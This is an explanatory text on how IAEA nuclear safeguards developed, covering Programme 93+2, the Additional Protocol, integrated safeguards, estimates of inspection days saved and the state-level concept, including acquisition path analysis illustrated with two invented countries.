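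Some governments have since argued that the Board's decisions applied only to individual countries, or that a chairman's summary is not a formal decision. But CSAs are substantially identical, and the Board had used a chairman's summary for serious matters before. It did so in June 1992, after Romania's new government told the IAEA that its predecessor had secretly reprocessed a small amount of plutonium in 1985.

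### Programme 93+2

In April 1993, the agency's advisory group of technical experts recommended measures to make safeguards stronger and cheaper, and in June the Board asked the Director General for concrete proposals. The Secretariat responded in December with Programme 93+2, named for the plan to complete the work within two years. Twenty member states took part by hosting trials, developing techniques or lending experts.

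The programme aimed to give the IAEA a better chance of finding hidden activities, which meant collecting more information and visiting more places, while keeping costs down. To do both, the Secretariat let one kind of check replace part of another. The IAEA inspected spent fuel every three months partly because a state might have a secret plant ready to extract the plutonium. If the agency could gain confidence that no such plant existed, it could inspect the fuel less often. The IAEA wrote that growing assurance that a state had no undeclared reprocessing or enrichment would provide a basis for relaxing timeliness goals, and so for cutting the cost of checks on natural and low enriched uranium fuel cycles.

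Sweden, Finland, Canada and Australia each tested an expanded declaration, in which a government described its nuclear sites, research and plans in much more detail than before. Preparing the first version took only two person-months in Canada, one to one and a half in Sweden, one in Australia, and three person-weeks in Finland. Sweden and Finland also tested combining fewer routine inspections with wider access for inspectors, and their national authorities estimated that their own inspection effort would fall by 20% overall.

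These were small trials in cooperative countries. The Secretariat expected only a limited net change in its own costs, provided that it introduced the new measures in a way that let savings offset expenses. It estimated that three specialists would be enough to keep the expanded declarations accessible and up to date. It also acknowledged that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities.

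In June 1995, the Secretariat divided the measures into two parts. Part 1 contained those it believed it could introduce under existing agreements, and Part 2 those that needed new legal authority. This allowed work to start while governments negotiated. One of the first new techniques was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces in and around a plant and laboratories look for tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. A plant where only low enriched uranium has been declared should not contain particles of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA introduced the method in 1996, but under a CSA alone inspectors could take samples only at places they already had a right to enter.

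In the mid-1990s, staff at the agency's headquarters began to write state evaluation reports, which bring together everything the agency knows about a country's nuclear programme. Until then, it had assessed its results plant by plant. Analysts compared the state's declarations with inspection results, trade data, scientific publications and, later, commercial satellite images. They might notice, for example, that a country had bought specialised equipment that its declared plants had no use for. The report would list this as a question, and the agency might have to write to the government or make a visit to answer it.

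This work grew quickly. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2005) records 328 reports on 105 states since the process began, including 78 in the year to June 2005. The agency's published annual conclusions came to depend on this work as well as on inspections. In its *Safeguards Statement for 2004*, the agency based its findings for each state on its verification results and all other relevant information it had.

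### What the Additional Protocol added

A Board committee open to all member states turned Part 2 into a legal text, which the Board approved as the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that concludes an additional protocol gives the agency information about activities that may involve no nuclear material but would help to make it, such as research on the nuclear fuel cycle and trade in specialised equipment. It also grants complementary access, the right to visit, at short notice, places beyond those open to routine inspection.

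| | Under a CSA alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, nuclear research without nuclear material, trade in specialised equipment, and future plans |
| Places open to inspectors | Agreed strategic points on routine inspections; other places only through a special inspection | Also any place on a nuclear site, mines, other declared locations, and places elsewhere if the agency has a question to resolve |
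| Usual notice | 24 hours or a week for routine inspections | Two hours at a site the inspectors are already visiting; otherwise 24 hours |
| Environmental samples | Where inspectors already have access | At a much wider range of locations |

Australia signed its protocol in September 1997 and in December became the first country to ratify one. It first had to amend its law to guarantee the IAEA access to privately owned land. *Integrated Safeguards*, by Carlson, Bragin and Leslie of Australia's safeguards office, describes visits under the protocol. Most took place at the nuclear research site at Lucas Heights, where inspectors on a routine inspection would ask to see another building and gain entry within two hours. Inspectors there once gave 24 hours' notice of a visit to a location about 1,100 km away. They gave five days' notice for the Ranger uranium mine in the Northern Territory,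 and the Australians still had difficulty arranging transport.

During one visit to Lucas Heights, Australia used managed access, which allows a state to protect sensitive information while letting inspectors answer their question. Managed access mattered to governments and companies worried about commercial secrets.

The protocol is voluntary, and many governments were slow to accept it. In the Tokyo speech, the IAEA counted 67 states that had signed a protocol but only 28 where one was in force. Another 19 NPT members with significant nuclear activities had not signed. Some states with protocols did not fulfil them. In mid-2005, 16 were late with either their initial declarations or their periodic ones for 2004. The initial declaration, on which everything else depends, was overdue from nine of these states.

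### How a state earns the broader conclusion

For a state that has only a CSA, the IAEA reports each year on declared material. If the state also has an AP, the agency may reach the broader conclusion, which covers all nuclear material in the country. Carlson and colleagues listed the conditions for a first positive finding about undeclared activities:

- the state has concluded an AP;
- it has met all the requirements of its safeguards agreement and protocol on time;
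- the IAEA has evaluated the state as a whole;
- the IAEA has concluded that the state has not diverted any declared material;
- inspectors have used complementary access where necessary and have found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

The agency's wording reflects the limits of this evidence. *IAEA Statements of Conclusions and Other Inspection Findings for Australia in 2019–20*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, quotes the Secretariat as having "found no indication" of diversion or of undeclared material and activities, and as concluding on this basis that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The strength of that conclusion depends on how thoroughly the agency looked, since a superficial search would also find no indication.

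Australia was the first country to receive the broader conclusion, for the year 2000, after three annual rounds of declarations, visits and evaluation. Most countries have waited between four and ten years after concluding a protocol. The agency draws the conclusion afresh each year, so in principle a state can lose it. Former diplomats in Vienna have said that this is unlikely in practice, which makes the first award very important.

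In return, the agency can apply integrated safeguards, the combination of CSA and AP measures that usually involves fewer routine inspections. Spent fuel is the clearest example. The three-month timeliness goal is based on the assumption that the state has a reprocessing plant ready. If the IAEA is satisfied that the state has no hidden plant, it extends the goal to a year, because a government that took the fuel would first have to build and test one.

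The power reactor in the earlier example took twelve person-days of inspection a year, including four quarterly visits of two person-days each. Dropping three of those visits leaves six person-days. If inspectors add one random visit a year, the total is eight, a third less than before.

Under the old system, plant operators could predict when inspectors would come, so a state that wanted to misuse a reactor could plan to finish and clean up between visits. With random inspections, which may come on any day, even one a year creates some risk of discovery throughout the year. In Australia, the IAEA specified an "average" of one random inspection a year, so that a second was still possible after the first.

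The argument justifies a much smaller reduction in inspections for material that is closer to use in a weapon. A state that already has separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium needs no secret reprocessing plant, so confidence that it lacks one adds little to the time inspectors have to detect a diversion. Carlson and colleagues noted that if Australia's fresh highly enriched fuel exceeded one significant quantity, the IAEA might return to monthly inspections or use remote monitoring with more random visits. They thought a large increase in inspections might be unnecessary if this was the only such stock in the country and the excess was small, a distinction the uniform rules did not allow.

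Integrated safeguards allowed the IAEA to treat identical plants in two countries differently, which it had avoided for two decades. It did not need to decide whether a government was friendly or democratic, because any state with a CSA could seek the same status by accepting the same protocol and scrutiny. But Carlson and colleagues warned that the agency would need transparent, objective criteria to avoid any suggestion of discrimination. The Secretariat still had to judge whether a state's answers to its questions were good enough.

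### From Australia to the largest programmes

Integrated safeguards began in Australia in January 2001. Australia had one operating research reactor and a large stock of spent highly enriched fuel that the IAEA had inspected four times a year. Under integrated safeguards, inspectors made one full inventory check, an average of one unannounced inspection, and five or six complementary access visits a year. Most of the access visits took place during trips the inspectors were already making. The agency gave three hours' notice of an unannounced inspection, typically at 7 a.m. for a 10 a.m. start, so that Australian officials could drive from Canberra.

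Carlson and colleagues expected Australia's total to fall from 18 person-days a year to 10, or by about 45%, though this depended on whether the IAEA would need extra trips to verify fuel shipments. DFAT's *Integrated Safeguards in Australia* gives the same percentage with the same qualification. It also notes that the IAEA had in effect moved some of the work to the state system. Because inspectors could arrive at any time, the operator had to update its accounts accurately almost immediately, rather than in time for a scheduled visit.

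Japan followed with integrated safeguards in September 2004. That month, the Japanese government and the IAEA began to study how to inspect a large site as a single unit. They started with the plutonium complex at Tokai, which included the reprocessing plant and a plutonium fuel plant, because it took up a significant share of the inspection days in Japan. A three-year trial began there in 2008.

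Inspectors at Tokai now checked the site by sector instead of by plant. Each sector contained one form of material, which could lie in more than one plant. Instruments at the boundaries measured nearly all the material that passed between sectors, without an inspector present. The operator sent in updated figures every week or month. Inspectors based at the site could pick a sector at random and enter it about two hours later, which the IAEA expected to do 30 to 36 times a year. The method made it harder to hide a loss by temporarily moving material from one plant to another, because the instruments would record the movement and inspectors might already be in the next sector.

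*The site approach*, by Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues from Japanese nuclear organisations and the government, reports that Japan's own inspectors used about 30% fewer person-days at Tokai than before. The figure excludes the two national inspectors who had to stand by for the IAEA's random visits. The paper suggests that the IAEA might have achieved a similar reduction, because the two teams worked together, but gives no measurement of it. It adds that Japan's total remained large even under integrated safeguards, because its fuel cycle was large and complex. Japan hoped the IAEA would use the days it saved for more significant problems elsewhere.

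Canada and Germany moved to integrated safeguards later. The IAEA reported that in mid-2005 Canadian officials were still meeting with the agency to discuss an integrated approach, while Euratom and the European Union's members were working out how to submit declarations under their protocols. By 2010 both countries were under integrated safeguards, which then covered all three of the countries that had used about half the safeguards budget in the early 1990s.

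During the year to mid-2005 the agency also adopted the state-level concept, under which its inspection plans for a country would take account of features such as the fuel cycle and the government's cooperation. It applied the concept first to states with integrated safeguards and intended to extend it to all states with a CSA, whether or not they had accepted an AP.

### How many inspection days it saved

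Early estimates of the savings were modest. In the Tokyo speech, the IAEA gave a preliminary forecast of 500 person-days saved a year across Japan, Canada and the European Union, at light water reactors, Canadian-type reactors, and plants that make fuel from natural or low enriched uranium. The agency equated this with about seven person-years of work, so one year of an inspector's employment provided only about 70 person-days inside plants, compared with 300 in the man-year of INFCIRC/153.

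In 2004, Xerri and Nackaerts argued for going beyond the limits on reductions in inspection effort. They estimated a cut of about 5% in all person-days, and about 20% at reactors and low enriched fuel plants. If the whole reduction came from those facilities, they accounted for about a quarter of inspection effort. The rest would have gone to places such as plutonium and enrichment plants, where the broader conclusion changes less. The forecast of 500 person-days would also be 5% of a total of 10,000, so the two estimates are at least compatible.

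In 2022, Jill Cooley and colleagues estimated that ending quarterly inspections had saved several hundred days at light water reactors. These estimates all come from specialists who could see how the inspection schedule had changed, but none is based on comparing a country's recorded totals before and after the change.

A statistical analysis published in 2024 suggested a much larger effect. It used the IAEA's annual reports and safeguards statements from 1980, when the agency began to publish person-days consistently, to 2022. Each year was one observation, with the world total of person-days as the outcome. The regression tried to explain that total with eight variables:

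- the amount of nuclear material under safeguards, in significant quantities;
- the number of nuclear facilities;
- the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants;
- the number of states with an AP;
- the number of data streams sent to the agency by remote equipment;
- the number of states under integrated safeguards;
- voluntary funding for safeguards;
- the calendar year.

With the other seven variables held constant, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with 176.4 fewer person-days a year. The result was statistically significant and barely changed (177.7) when the analysis left out the number of facilities. It remained large and significant when the only variables were APs, integrated safeguards and the year.

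The coefficient seems too large to be the saving in a typical state. Australia used only 18 person-days before the change, so it could not have saved 176. Across 15 states (Japan, Canada and the 13 European Union members that then had no nuclear weapons), the coefficient implies a reduction of about 2,650 person-days, more than five times the IAEA's forecast for the same states. The forecast left out plutonium and enrichment plants, which may explain part of the difference.

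In 2022, 69 states were under integrated safeguards. Multiplying 69 by the coefficient of 176.4 gives a saving of about 12,200 person-days a year. Inspectors spent a little over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, a broader measure than person-days that in 2021 included 2,136 days of pandemic quarantine. Taken literally, the coefficient implies that inspection effort would be nearly double its present level without integrated safeguards.

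The explanation probably lies in the coefficient for additional protocols (APs), which was similar in size but positive, meaning that each protocol was associated with more inspection days. Every state under integrated safeguards also has a protocol, so the two effects nearly cancel out for these states. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that accepting a protocol and later receiving the broader conclusion leaves a state with 176 fewer person-days than it had at the start. It fits better with the view that the protocol first adds work and the broader conclusion then removes it. Total person-days rose unevenly over the whole period.

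The data also make it difficult to separate the effects. There are only 43 yearly totals for eight variables, most of the variables rose together for decades, and no states were under integrated safeguards before 2001. Because the data contain no figures for individual countries, the analysis could not test whether inspection fell in the states that received the broader conclusion or elsewhere. The estimate for remote monitoring is a reason to be cautious about the other results. The model associated each remote data stream with about 2.5 more person-days, although the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring had saved about 277 person-days in 2010. Inspectors may have used the saved time for other tasks, or the model may have attributed to remote monitoring an increase that had another cause.

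As a check, the calculation was repeated with the number of inspections in place of person-days. In the full model, integrated safeguards had no statistically significant effect, and the sign for APs reversed, so that more protocols were associated with fewer inspections. Integrated safeguards became significant only in a reduced model that left out APs and the number and type of plants. In that model, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about ten fewer inspections a year, but the model explained little of the variation. An inspection can involve several people for several days, so the two measures need not change together. Still, a large saving in person-days should reduce the number of inspections somewhat, particularly if it comes from cancelling quarterly inspections.

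The evidence supports only the claim that integrated safeguards removed some routine inspections at reactors and low enriched fuel plants. Early estimates of several hundred person-days saved a year are more plausible than 12,200. In November 2004 the Director General reported two reviews to the Board, one by outside evaluators and one by the technical advisory group. Both concluded that integrated safeguards offered the best opportunity for greater effectiveness and efficiency, particularly in states with large nuclear programmes, but neither conclusion was a measurement of what the agency had saved.

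Person-days also exclude the headquarters and laboratory work that made the reductions possible. In 2004, inspectors took about twice as many environmental samples as in 2003, and the laboratories fell behind. The IAEA told its Tokyo audience that the savings were "far from sufficient" to offset the new demands, especially for staff. In 2002 voluntary contributions had exceeded 20% of the regular budget, and the agency wanted its members to provide about $20 million more a year for safeguards. It could not pay regular inspectors out of voluntary money, so spending fewer days in Japanese or Canadian power stations did not automatically allow more inspection elsewhere.

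## How a state-level approach sets inspection effort

In 2013 and 2014, Director General Yukiya Amano sent the Board two reports on how the IAEA plans safeguards for a state as a whole. The General Conference had asked for the first, the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). It prompted so many questions that the Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states before Amano submitted a much longer one, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The state-level concept, as Amano explained it there, has five elements:

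- objectives for each state, which the IAEA derives from the state's safeguards agreement and from an analysis of how the state could obtain weapons material;
- a state-level approach written for that state, and a yearly plan to carry it out;
- six state-specific factors, which the IAEA takes into account throughout;
- the evaluation of all the information the IAEA holds about the state that bears on safeguards;
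- a yearly conclusion about the state.

By 2014 the agency was already applying most of these elements to every state. The exception was the state-level approach, which it had written only for the 53 states under integrated safeguards. Those approaches started with the Safeguards Criteria and reduced the number of checks. Under the new method, planners start with the ways a state could obtain weapons material and add only the checks that would detect them.

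A state evaluation group does most of this work. The IAEA has one for every state with a safeguards agreement. A country officer from one of the inspection divisions leads the group, and the other members are safeguards staff who know, for example, the kinds of plant the state operates.

| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set generic objectives | The Secretariat, for all states with the same type of agreement | Three aims for every CSA state |
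| Analyse acquisition paths | The state evaluation group | A list of plausible paths, with a time for each |
| Set technical objectives and rank them | The state evaluation group | A list of steps to detect, with priorities |
| Choose measures | The state evaluation group, which consults the state about work on its territory | The state-level approach, after internal review |
| Plan the year | The state evaluation group | The annual implementation plan |
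| Carry out the plan | Inspectors in the field, analysts at headquarters | Counts, measurements, samples and images |
| Evaluate the results | The state evaluation group | A state evaluation report |
| Draw the conclusion | The Director General, on a committee's recommendation | A finding that goes to the Board |

### From the agreement to a list of paths

The three generic objectives for a CSA state, which concern diversion, misuse of declared sites and hidden activities, are too broad to plan inspections from. An inspector cannot tell from them whether to worry more about a hidden enrichment plant or the fuel in a reactor's cooling pond.

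Acquisition path analysis makes the objectives specific. An acquisition path is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain nuclear material suitable for a weapon. The analysis does not cover the design and assembly of the weapon. According to *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014), a paper by IAEA staff, the state evaluation groups follow an internal guide with four stages.

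In the first stage, the group gathers what the IAEA knows about the state's past, present and planned nuclear work. Most of this is what governments report about their own programmes. In 2014 the agency was receiving about 700,000 entries in accounting reports and about 2,100 AP declarations a year. Staff check the reports against each other and against other records. For instance, some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding, so analysts can compare a state's declared stock of depleted uranium with an IAEA database of radiotherapy centres. Information that governments supply about other states makes up a very small share, and the agency has found some of it not credible.

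In the second stage, the group draws the paths, often as a diagram. Renda, Kim and colleagues, in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, a paper from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, list the five kinds of step that a path can contain:

- mining uranium or thorium and processing it to a stage short of the purity that fuel making or enrichment requires;
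- diverting declared material from a declared site or during transport;
- misusing a declared plant to make or process undeclared material;
- making or processing material in a hidden plant;
- importing nuclear material without declaring it.

These steps can be combined in many ways, and a physicist could describe paths for almost any country, so the group keeps only the plausible ones. Under the IAEA guidance that Renda and colleagues cite, a path is technically plausible if the state could use it to obtain at least one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. A country with no nuclear industry may have no plausible path, while one with an enrichment plant has several short ones.

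In the third stage, analysts assess whether the state could carry out each step. They use the Physical Model, a collection of IAEA documents that describes the known technologies and the signs that a state may be using them. Renda and colleagues explain that it grades these signs, called indicators, by how much they prove. A strong indicator always accompanies an activity and is enough to establish it. A medium indicator always accompanies the activity but can have other causes. A weak indicator may be connected with the activity, but the activity can occur without it. A published paper on separating metals with solvents would be weak evidence of a plan to extract plutonium, since chemists have many other reasons to study it.

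In the fourth stage, the group estimates how long each path would take from beginning to end.

The IAEA does a narrower analysis for countries without a CSA, because its agreements there do not cover the whole nuclear industry. This diversion path analysis covers only how a state could remove material from a plant under safeguards or, in the three countries with item-specific agreements, misuse the plant. At a research reactor, for example, a state could remove fresh fuel, fuel in the core or spent fuel, or secretly irradiate uranium to make plutonium.

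### Technical objectives and priorities

For each step on a path, the group sets a technical objective of detecting that step. In one example from the IAEA's 2014 report, a state has a research reactor and a plant that converts uranium from one chemical form to another. It could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a hidden workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract the plutonium at another hidden site. The group would set four technical objectives, one for each step. Taking the uranium falls under the generic objective on diversion, irradiating the targets under the one on misuse of declared sites, and the work at the two hidden sites under the one on undeclared activities.

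The IAEA cannot pursue every objective with equal effort, so the group assigns priorities. It takes five things into account:

- the state's nuclear industry and its technical ability to obtain weapons material by that path;
- in states without a CSA, the state's technical ability to divert material or misuse a plant;
- the stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, with priority for material from which a state could readily make weapons;
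- how effectively the IAEA is able to address the objective;
- the number of paths that the objective covers.

The number of paths matters because paths often share steps. A state that wants plutonium must extract it from irradiated material, such as spent fuel from a power station or targets from a research reactor. A check that would expose undeclared reprocessing therefore helps with both paths. The IAEA gave no weights for these considerations, so two groups could rank the objectives differently from the same facts. It relied on written guidance, training and review by a departmental committee to keep the groups consistent.

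The priorities determine how often the IAEA carries out each measure and how closely inspectors look. Where possible, the group lists more than one measure for each objective, so it can compare costs and have an alternative if one fails. To detect the removal of spent fuel, for example, the IAEA could use cameras that send data to Vienna, unannounced inspections, or both.

This is the main practical difference from the Safeguards Criteria. The IAEA developed the Criteria in the 1980s from a similar analysis of how someone could divert material from a plant, but the finished rules listed only the activities, not the objectives behind them, so staff concentrated on completing the list. A camera failure counted as a missed activity even if other evidence showed that the fuel was still there. Under a state-level approach, the group asks whether that other evidence meets the objective.

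### The six state-specific factors

The IAEA presented its six state-specific factors as a complete list, and staff may not add to it. The examples below come from the 2014 report and from *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, a paper by Cooley and Moran, two specialists at the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant.

| Factor | Example that could lower effort | Example that could raise effort |
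|---|---|---|
| 1. Type of agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion | The state has the broader conclusion, so checks on spent fuel can be less frequent | The state has an AP but no broader conclusion, so the IAEA does extra work to reach one |
| 2. Nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities | The state cannot enrich uranium or reprocess fuel | The state could build a centrifuge enrichment plant, so the IAEA looks harder for the uranium gas it would need |
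| 3. Technical capabilities of the state's accounting system | State inspectors share equipment and joint inspections with the IAEA, as Euratom's do | The state authority cannot ensure that its reports are accurate |
| 4. The IAEA's ability to use certain measures | Plants can transmit camera data to Vienna | National law forbids sending the data abroad, so the IAEA needs another measure |
| 5. Cooperation between the state and the IAEA | Reports arrive complete and on time | The state delays visas or obstructs access |
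| 6. The IAEA's experience in the state | Plant operators attach IAEA electronic seals to shipments, which saves a visit | Cloudy water in a spent-fuel pond makes the fuel hard to verify |

These factors affect the plan at different points. A state's nuclear industry and technical skills shape the paths, because a country that can already reprocess fuel has a shorter route to plutonium. Its agreement determines which generic objectives apply and which measures the IAEA may use. Cooley and Moran argue that the accounting system, cooperation and experience should change neither the paths nor the technical objectives. A late report gives a government no new way to obtain plutonium, but inspectors may have to check more records, take more measurements or stay longer to reach the same level of confidence.

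Poor cooperation can have innocent causes. Cooley and Moran note that a state authority may lack money, staff, legal powers or an understanding of what its agreement requires. They think the IAEA should first help it improve, usually through training, and add checks in the meantime if needed. If the state is unwilling to improve, the Director General may inform the Board. Cooperation also includes the IAEA's own conduct, such as how promptly it announces visits and answers the state's questions.

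The benefit of a good accounting system is limited because the national authority is part of the government, and the IAEA has to assume that it would take part in any diversion the government planned. Inspectors can therefore use the authority's equipment only after checking that it is genuine and calibrating it independently. Cooley and Moran reported that the IAEA had not found a way to rely on a state's inspection records without making its own inspections less effective.

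Remote monitoring shows how much the fourth factor depends on practical arrangements. The IAEA had been using it since 1999, but by the end of 2013 its 278 remotely monitored camera and radiation systems were at 123 facilities in only 22 states. If a state cannot accept a particular measure, the IAEA looks for a substitute rather than treating this as a failure, but the substitute may require more visits.

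### Illustration: two countries with the same reactors

Arvia and Belmar are invented countries, and the times and inspection days below are also invented. Each country has a CSA, an AP, the broader conclusion, two identical power reactors and one research reactor. The only difference is that Arvia's research reactor has hot cells, which are shielded rooms where staff handle highly radioactive material with remote equipment.

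The IAEA used this path as an example in 2014. It begins with the diversion of spent fuel, continues with undeclared reprocessing in the hot cell of a declared research reactor, and ends with plutonium metal. If each spent fuel assembly contains 450 kg of fuel, including 4 kg of plutonium, either country would need two assemblies, or 900 kg of fuel, to obtain one significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg).

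Arvia's engineers would need three months to fit the hot cells with chemical equipment. If the cells can process 50 kg of fuel a week, the 900 kg would take 18 weeks, or about four months. Removing the fuel and converting the plutonium to metal would take another month each, for a total of nine months. Belmar would first have to build a hidden reprocessing plant, which would take three years. If the plant processed 100 kg a week, it would need nine weeks, or about two months. Removing the fuel and converting the plutonium would again take a month each, for a total of 40 months.

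Both paths are plausible because both take less than five years, but the checks differ.

| Step | Arvia | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Removing spent fuel from a power reactor | Higher priority: a yearly inventory check and two random inspections at each reactor | Lower priority: a yearly inventory check and one random inspection at each reactor |
| Reprocessing the fuel | Detect undeclared reprocessing in the hot cells, by inspecting them and comparing them with their declared design | Detect a hidden plant, using satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and complementary access to research institutes |
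| Converting the plutonium to metal | Detect undeclared conversion, using published information and complementary access | The same |

The difference at the power reactors comes from timing. The usual reason for the one-year goal for spent fuel under integrated safeguards applies to Belmar, which has no reprocessing plant, but Arvia already has a place to reprocess the fuel. Arvia could have plutonium metal nine months after starting, possibly before the next yearly inspection, so the group adds a random inspection. The IAEA would still look for hidden plants in Arvia, but Arvia's quickest path does not require a hidden plant.

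In the earlier example of a power reactor, the yearly inventory check took six person-days and a short visit took two. At that rate, Arvia's two power reactors would receive 20 person-days a year and Belmar's 16. If one inspector also made four two-day visits to Arvia's research reactor and one to Belmar's, Arvia's total would be 28 person-days and Belmar's 18. Uniform rules would have given each country 24 person-days at its power reactors, or a total of 26 if they also required one such visit to the research reactor.

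The lower figure for Belmar depends on analysis and complementary access, which are not included in the person-day count. Belmar's 40 months are a warning period only if the IAEA notices the plant while Belmar is building it. If the plant already existed, Belmar could turn spent fuel into metal in four months, faster than Arvia. The agency can safely reduce its visits to Belmar's reactors only if its analysts and complementary access would probably reveal such a plant.

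The legal ceilings still apply. If Arvia's research reactor were below the threshold of five effective kilograms, inspectors could make only one routine visit a year instead of four, no matter how important the hot cells were. The group would have to rely more on visits to verify the building's design and on complementary access under the AP.

### Putting numbers on paths and factors

The illustration depends on time estimates, which Renda and colleagues consider the hardest part of the analysis. The difficulty of a step depends on who is attempting it. Experience with one chemical process may help a country's engineers with another, but nobody knows exactly how much time it would save them. The country may also conceal what it can do by discouraging scientists from publishing, buying equipment through intermediaries or hiding a small plant inside another secure site. Renda and colleagues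 warn that a simple reprocessing plant or a small enrichment plant may be very difficult to observe, particularly before it starts operating.

Errors in estimating how long a path would take matter most near the five-year limit. If analysts estimate six years for a path that would really take four, they will leave it out, and the IAEA will set no technical objectives for it. The same error on a path estimated at two years would change its priority but not remove it from the plan.

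*Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* proposes a more formal method with three steps. Analysts first represent the state's nuclear capabilities as a network, then use the network to rank all the plausible acquisition paths. Finally, in a strategic assessment, they compare the state's options for breaking or keeping its commitments with the IAEA's options for detecting a violation.

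Game theory offers a way to make this comparison. Suppose that a government gains nothing by complying, values success on a path at 10, and would lose 10 if the IAEA caught it. If the chance of detection is 50%, its expected gains and losses cancel out, and at any higher chance it expects to lose by trying. If a slower and more expensive path is worth only 2.5 to the government, the break-even chance falls to 20%. The break-even chance is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. An inspectorate could put more effort into the most attractive paths until none of them was worth trying.

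The weakness of this calculation is that analysts have to assume values for the gain and the loss, because nobody can observe what a government would gain or lose. If they estimated these values separately for each government, they would be judging how much it wanted a bomb, which the IAEA says its method does not involve. They could instead use the same values for every state and let the gain vary only with the length and difficulty of the path. The results would then be consistent but would still depend on the assumed values.

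It is also difficult to combine the chances of detection along a whole path. Suppose inspectors in Arvia have a 50% chance of discovering the missing fuel and an independent 50% chance of discovering the work in the hot cells. They then have a 75% chance of discovering at least one. In 2014, however, the IAEA planned to set such probabilities only for declared sites and to describe the level of effort for hidden activities in more general terms. It could therefore calculate only part of the protection along Belmar's path, where the most important step is building a hidden plant.

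Nakao and colleagues reported that state evaluation groups had difficulty applying the guide, and proposed clearer assessment forms and supporting software. The IAEA later developed a tool called Pathfinder. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026), in *PATHFINDER*, say it gives groups a standard way to analyse paths and the minimum frequency and intensity of checks that each objective requires.

Cooley and Moran considered scoring the state-specific factors numerically and decided that this would not be meaningful. Analysts can grade individual practices, recording, for instance, that a state's slowness in issuing visas makes inspections less efficient, or that its refusal to let inspectors observe sampling makes them less effective. But adding the grades together would require weights, which would have to differ with each state's nuclear industry and would be open to political influence.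 A total score would also be of little use to planners, because it would not show whether the problem was a late report or a locked door. The paper instead recommends a worksheet for the sixth factor. For each question, such as whether unannounced inspections are possible, staff record the answer, the effect on safeguards, and whether the approach for the state or for one plant should change.

### The yearly plan and the conclusion

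The state-level approach sets the objectives and lists the measures that could meet them. The state evaluation group turns this approach into an annual implementation plan, which schedules specific activities in the field and at headquarters. To prepare the plan, the group needs the operating schedules of the state's plants, including the dates when reactors will refuel and operators will count their stock. The group can change the plan during the year if inspectors find something unexpected or a plant alters its schedule.

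The IAEA then evaluates whether the plan was good enough to meet the objectives, whether staff carried out all of it, and whether the work met the objectives to the intended level. Inspectors could complete every visit and still fall short, for example because they could not measure the fuel well enough. The IAEA may then plan additional activities.

The group also follows up on inconsistencies, such as a building that appears on a satellite image but not on the state's site map. The IAEA draws a conclusion only after it has dealt with all such questions and found nothing it considers a safeguards concern.

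The same group writes the approach, plans the year's activities and evaluates the results, so it could overlook weaknesses in its own work. The IAEA tries to limit this risk by requiring several reviews. The division that runs inspections in the state reviews the group's evaluation report, and the division's director clears it. A departmental committee and a separate quality-control section then examine the report. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports it to the Board. All of these reviewers except the Director General work in the Department of Safeguards.

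### States without an Additional Protocol or the broader conclusion

The method gives the IAEA much less freedom in some states than in others. For a state with a CSA but no AP, the IAEA said in 2013 that its yearly plan would cover all the technical objectives on all the plausible paths. The Safeguards Criteria would remain the main basis for setting the amount of inspection at declared plants, which would not normally change from year to year. To look for hidden activities, the agency would use its powers under the CSA, evaluate all available information and ask the state to explain anything unclear. If the answers were inadequate, it could request a special inspection.

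A state with an AP but no broader conclusion receives much the same treatment at its declared plants. The IAEA also uses complementary access and the state's additional declarations, and it puts considerable effort into reaching the broader conclusion for the first time.

If a state has the broader conclusion, the IAEA can select which objectives to pursue each year instead of pursuing every objective on every path. It gives the most attention to material that the state could use directly in a weapon and maintains appropriate coverage of the rest. These priorities, rather than the Criteria, determine the number of inspections at declared plants. The IAEA expected fewer inspections in these states than under its earlier integrated safeguards plans.

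Without the broader conclusion, Arvia and Belmar would therefore have received almost identical inspections at their power reactors. The IAEA would still have used the path analysis to look for different hidden activities in each state, but the analysis would have had little effect on inspection days at declared plants. In 2014 the IAEA allowed for "some flexibility" in states without the broader conclusion, while keeping the Criteria as the main basis for inspections.

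The agency's 2014 spending shows how much the broader conclusion mattered. The last column divides each group's share of the budget by its share of the nuclear material.

| Group of states | Number of states | Share of all material under safeguards | Share of safeguards budget | Budget share per 1% of material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | About 50% | About 0.7% |
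| CSA and AP, without the broader conclusion | 54 | About 2% | About 8% | About 4% |
| CSA only | 55 | 2% | More than 20% | More than 10% |

By this measure, the IAEA spent at least 15 times as much on the same amount of material in states with only a CSA as in states under integrated safeguards. The difference reflects more than whether a state has accepted the AP. Small programmes cost more per tonne because an inspector has to make the journey however little material there is. Most of the large stocks are also in countries with many power reactors, where much of the material is in spent fuel or low enriched uranium. The figures do not show what inspecting the same states would have cost under uniform rules.

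Larger states without an AP were also slow to receive state-level approaches. The IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach* counts 133 CSA states with an approach at the end of 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, counts 132, of which 27 had a CSA but no AP. All 27 had a small quantities protocol, and so had little or no nuclear material to inspect.

### What the method may not do

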